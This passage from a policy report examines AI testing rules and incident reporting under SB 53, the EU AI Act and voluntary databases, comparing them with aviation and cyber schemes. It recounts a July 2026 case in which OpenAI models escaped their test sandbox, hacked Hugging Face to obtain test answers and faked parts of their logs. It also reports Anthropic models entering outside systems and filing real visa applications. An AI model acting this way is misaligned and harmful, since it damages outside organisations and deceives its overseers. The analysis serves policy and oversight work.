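David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition, Axios reported in December. The worry has some basis, since testing takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a round of tests cost $5 million, it would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company with $5 billion and 10% at one with $50 million. Anthropic, which already does a lot of testing, would lose less from such a law than a rival that does little.

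Exempting smaller companies, as SB 53 does for its heaviest duties, would reduce this burden. But it could also exempt a small company with a very capable model, so a threshold based on capability might work better than one based on revenue. Companies can capture voluntary rules too. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the September accord that Meta then signed. The charge of capture is therefore a reason to look closely at who writes the rules, binding or voluntary.

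A more practical objection is that the science of testing is new and, according to STREAM, has many known problems. A law that named particular tests could therefore keep bad ones in use for years. Legislators could avoid this by requiring access for qualified testers and letting them choose the tests.

Outside testing could also leak secrets. Testers may learn about a model's unreleased abilities, see test questions that would become useless if later models trained on them, or find weaknesses in its safeguards that the company has not yet fixed. Most tests only require sending the model prompts, which does not expose its weights. But evaluators working inside a company, as Amodei proposes, would see much more. In Wang's study, Anthropic was the only one of the 16 companies that had publicly described a programme to detect insider threats. Legislators would probably need to set security standards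 for both companies and testers before companies admit outside evaluators.

Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and that Congress is deadlocked. The September accord left open the possibility of turning its steps into law "over time". Until then, the auditors due by 31 December will work for the companies they audit.

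## Reporting AI incidents: voluntary databases and the laws of 2025 and 2026

Developers run tests to catch dangerous behaviour before it does damage, and incident reports cover what the tests missed. An incident report is a structured account of a harm or near miss involving an AI system, and it can go to a public database, a regulator or other developers. Volunteers and researchers set up the first databases. Since 2025, laws in Europe and the United States have begun to require reports from the largest developers. In July 2026 an OpenAI test went wrong in a way that California's law did not cover.

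### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can send it a link to a published account of an AI system that caused harm or nearly did. Editors review the account, attach it to an incident and complete the entry with a description, a date, the organisations that built and used the system, and those it harmed.

The AI Incident Database's entry for the July 2026 incident, *Incident 1604* (2026), links to 12 accounts. Eight are press articles, one is a post by the company that OpenAI's models attacked, and one is by outside researchers. Although the incident drew worldwide attention, only the remaining two came from OpenAI, which had published both on its own website anyway. The editors had to infer the date of the incident from the victim's description.

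The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets shared policy standards, runs a similar service called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It automatically collects news stories and classifies them. Both services count only what journalists, researchers or companies choose to publish, so a rise in recorded incidents may mean that AI is causing more harm or that more reporters are covering it. They also include few near misses inside companies, because outsiders seldom hear of them.

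In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, so that different databases and governments could collect the same information. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. They cover what happened, the type and severity of the harm, who suffered it, the industry, and what the AI system was supposed to do. Like the shared format for test results, the framework makes reports easier to compare but gives developers no reason to file them.

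### What pilots get for reporting

Aviation has the best-known voluntary reporting scheme. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly cleared the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to pass the warning to TWA.

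The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the collection of reports. Since then the Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked roughly like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a description of something that went wrong or nearly did.
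2. NASA's analysts read it and may phone the person for more details.
3. NASA returns the slip with the person's name and contact details, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.
4. It adds the anonymous report to a public database and sends out alerts about urgent hazards.

The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for breaking a rule if the pilot filed a report within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and a separate federal board investigates accidents.

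The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now receives around 100,000 a year. It has collected more than two million in total. Under the adoption rule, the immunity is a stand-alone benefit, because a pilot who has strayed into the wrong airspace is better off filing a report even if no other pilot does.

That benefit exists only because the FAA can punish pilots who stay silent. An AI developer would gain little from immunity if no rule exposed it to a penalty. Anonymity would also be harder to provide. Hundreds of thousands of people fly or maintain aircraft, but only a handful of companies train the strongest AI models, so readers could often identify the company from a description of the incident, even with the name removed.

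### Sharing cyber-threat data

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shielded companies from lawsuits over sharing cyber-threat indicators, but did not penalize them for declining to share. An indicator is a technical clue to an attack, such as the address of a computer that sends out malicious software. In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security opened a free service to exchange indicators automatically.

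The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the service had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that participation had also fallen. Much of the drop in indicators came from one federal agency that stopped contributing because of security concerns, so the figure overstates companies' loss of interest. But an earlier review had found that many indicators came with too little context to be useful, and companies could get better information from commercial services or industry groups.

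The lawsuit shield reduced the legal risk of sharing but added little benefit. The act's protections also lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a government shutdown, and Congress restored them that November for only a few months.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53, the California law that sets minimum contents for frontier developers' transparency reports, also requires these developers to report "critical safety incidents". Its reporting threshold, meaning the conditions an event must meet before a report is required, consists of four categories:

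1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

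The first three categories all require actual harm. According to the San Francisco Public Press, lawmakers weakened the provision on reporting hacking incidents before passing the bill. Amendments limited some categories to events that cause harm, in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the clause as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, the reporting form is required to ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing the incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

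Members of the public can also file reports through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. As CalMatters explained, the state may share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with parts removed. From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly summary without company names.

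New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, although New York requires reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Because the definition is shared, developers do not have to classify one event three different ways, but an incident that falls outside one law probably falls outside all three.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These are events that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A code of practice that companies can sign to show compliance sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure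 to 15 days for serious harm to property. It also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, even if nobody is hurt, a category that California's law does not include.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards for this purpose. The models left the test environment and entered the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

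Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the incident against the four categories. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so the first three do not apply. The fourth applies only to incidents that meet all three of its conditions.

The first is deception against the developer. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they may have been using whatever means they had to finish the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

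The second condition is that the behaviour happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably met this condition, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says instead that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself.

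The third condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet. A model that can break into a company might help cause a disaster, but so might almost any more capable model. The incident caused limited financial damage and fell far short of the 50 deaths or serious injuries in the law's definition.

They concluded that a report was arguably not required. They also objected that the law requires a report in this category only if the model was deceptive and the risk has gone up, although a developer often cannot tell whether either is true until somebody has investigated.

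The state reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The most relevant evidence came out later that month, after Snow spoke, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes it much easier to argue that the first condition is met, but it does not settle the third.

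State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the incident would have fallen under his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of events such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, even if no one had been injured. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so a developer could have made much the same argument about risk.

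### What the companies published

Both companies disclosed the incident. The dates in the table come from Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, and the later accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Who published | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one |
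| 27 July | Hugging Face | A 23-page technical account, which dated the attack to 9–13 July |
| 28 July | OpenAI | Seven bullet points, one of which said the models had also entered four accounts on other services |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research | A study of the models' behaviour, based on access that OpenAI gave them |

OpenAI's post of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) described the findings as preliminary and said the company was sharing them to help defenders understand what the models could now do. OpenAI also informed law enforcement. On the weekend of 18 and 19 July, its staff reportedly saw the first signs that their models were responsible. If SB 53 had applied from then, its 15-day deadline would have fallen on 2 or 3 August. OpenAI told the public well before it would have had to tell the state, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference.

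The amount of detail mattered more. The short statement SB 53 requires could be a single paragraph. Arnold and Llerena listed questions it would leave open, such as how secure the test environment was, how the company found out, how quickly it warned the victims, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Hugging Face's long account filled some of the gaps in OpenAI's short one, but many incidents have no victim able to investigate and willing to publish.

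The outside study had limits too. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, how well it had investigated or whether it had fixed the problem, so they could explain much more about the models than about the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation, and he can ask about the subjects the researchers had to leave out.

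More cases emerged once developers began searching their records. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed incidents of its own. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

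In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government.

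These disclosures suggest that some developers will report incidents without being forced to. But OpenAI made its first disclosure after the victim had gone public, and Reuters, not OpenAI, revealed that the company's agents had hijacked a German website in May. KQED pointed out in July that other developers may have had incidents they did not report. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies were still deciding at the end of November how, when and what to report.

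### Attempts to widen the rules

According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state in August to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A year earlier the company had wanted fewer state requirements. Its letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), argued that a developer that signed the EU's code or a federal agreement should count as complying with state law.

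OpenAI's wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not Anthropic's visa applications, which reached a public website without bypassing any security. The duty to monitor is the most useful part of the proposal, because a developer cannot report an incident it never noticed.

On 18 September Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations, which included expanded incident reporting, safety standards set by the state and the power to order a dangerous model shut down. Most of these changes would require legislation.

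A wider definition could still make reporting depend on something hard to prove. Arnold and Llerena warned that "loss of control" is as hard to prove as "deception". They would let either one trigger a report but would not require either one for a report. They prefer to ask whether the event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, for instance because it was unexpected, revealed an advanced ability in hacking or biology, or exposed a security failure.

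In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames the recent failures on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If he is right, the most valuable part of an incident report would be its description of the test environment, and whether the model meant to deceive anyone would matter much less. He suggests that Congress could set up a reporting regime.

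Federal officials have so far relied on instructions not backed by statute. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), a September press release from the California governor's office, stressed that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal rule instead of its own only if the federal rule is at least as strict.

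Some researchers want to change what happens after a report arrives. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, counts the sorting of incident reports among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also argues that the state should ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

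GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* goes further and argues that incidents need independent investigation. It notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but that EU rules do not require an outside investigation. The European Commission could still investigate an incident itself, because since August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents and evaluate models.

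All these proposals focus on the largest companies. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting on smaller and openly available models too. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration in June that models anyone can download could power a self-spreading computer worm. SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents with their less powerful models.

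### How low to set the threshold

The five questions show why reporting works better in aviation than it has so far in the other two fields.

| Question | Aviation safety reports | Cyber-threat indicators | AI developers' incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it help the first adopter alone? | Yes, through protection from penalties | Hardly | Rarely, and it may bring bad publicity |
| Who pays, and who benefits? | The reporter pays in time, taxpayers fund NASA, and everyone who flies benefits | Companies prepare the data, and other companies benefit | The developer pays in reputation, and rivals, possible victims and the public benefit |
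| What happens if nobody acts? | Others may repeat the mistake | Each company relies on its own sources | The public learns of it only from a victim, a researcher or a journalist |
| Who checks? | NASA's analysts may question the reporter | Whoever receives the data | Usually nobody outside the company |
| What does refusal cost? | The loss of protection if the FAA finds out | Nothing | Nothing below the legal threshold |

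A lower reporting threshold for AI incidents would mainly give officials earlier information. If a law requires reports only after deaths or a billion dollars in damage, officials will already have seen the events on the news. OpenAI's irregular activity in May might have been a useful warning. If the law had required a short report on it within 15 days, officials could have known about it weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, though they might not have recognised its importance or acted.

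The extra work for developers would be small if reports stayed as short as SB 53 allows, but companies would still pay lawyers to check each one, and the state would need enough staff to read them. Arnold and Llerena suggest cutting the cost by letting companies report less urgent events in batches. For urgent events, a company could send a brief notice immediately and the details after dealing with the problem.

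The more serious problem with a low threshold is that it can make companies look worse for searching harder. Suppose two developers each have 20 near misses a year. One reads its agents' logs closely and finds 18, while the other checks a small sample and finds two. If both must report what they find and the reports become public, the careful developer looks nine times as dangerous. Its managers may question whether they need to read so many logs. The burst of discoveries after July 2026 suggests that this is a real risk, because developers found several past incidents only when they had a reason to search.

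Confidential reports reduce this problem, and SB 53 already provides for them. A duty to monitor, as OpenAI proposed, would help more, because it would stop a developer from keeping its incident count low by not looking for incidents. Lawmakers could also follow aviation in waiving penalties for developers that promptly report honest mistakes, while fining those that conceal them. The waiver should cover only the state's penalties, so that victims such as Hugging Face can still claim compensation.

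On balance, the case for a low threshold is strong when the report is short and confidential. It is weaker for detailed or public reports, which take more work to prepare and could reveal security flaws before anyone has fixed them. A law can combine a low threshold with a higher one, for example by requiring a one-page notice when a model leaves its test environment, and a full account and an independent investigation when an outside organisation is harmed.

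California's current law, SB 53, has only the high threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. The state's first yearly summary of critical safety incidents is due after 1 January 2027. As officials interpreted the law in August, the summary does not have to mention the Hugging Face incident.
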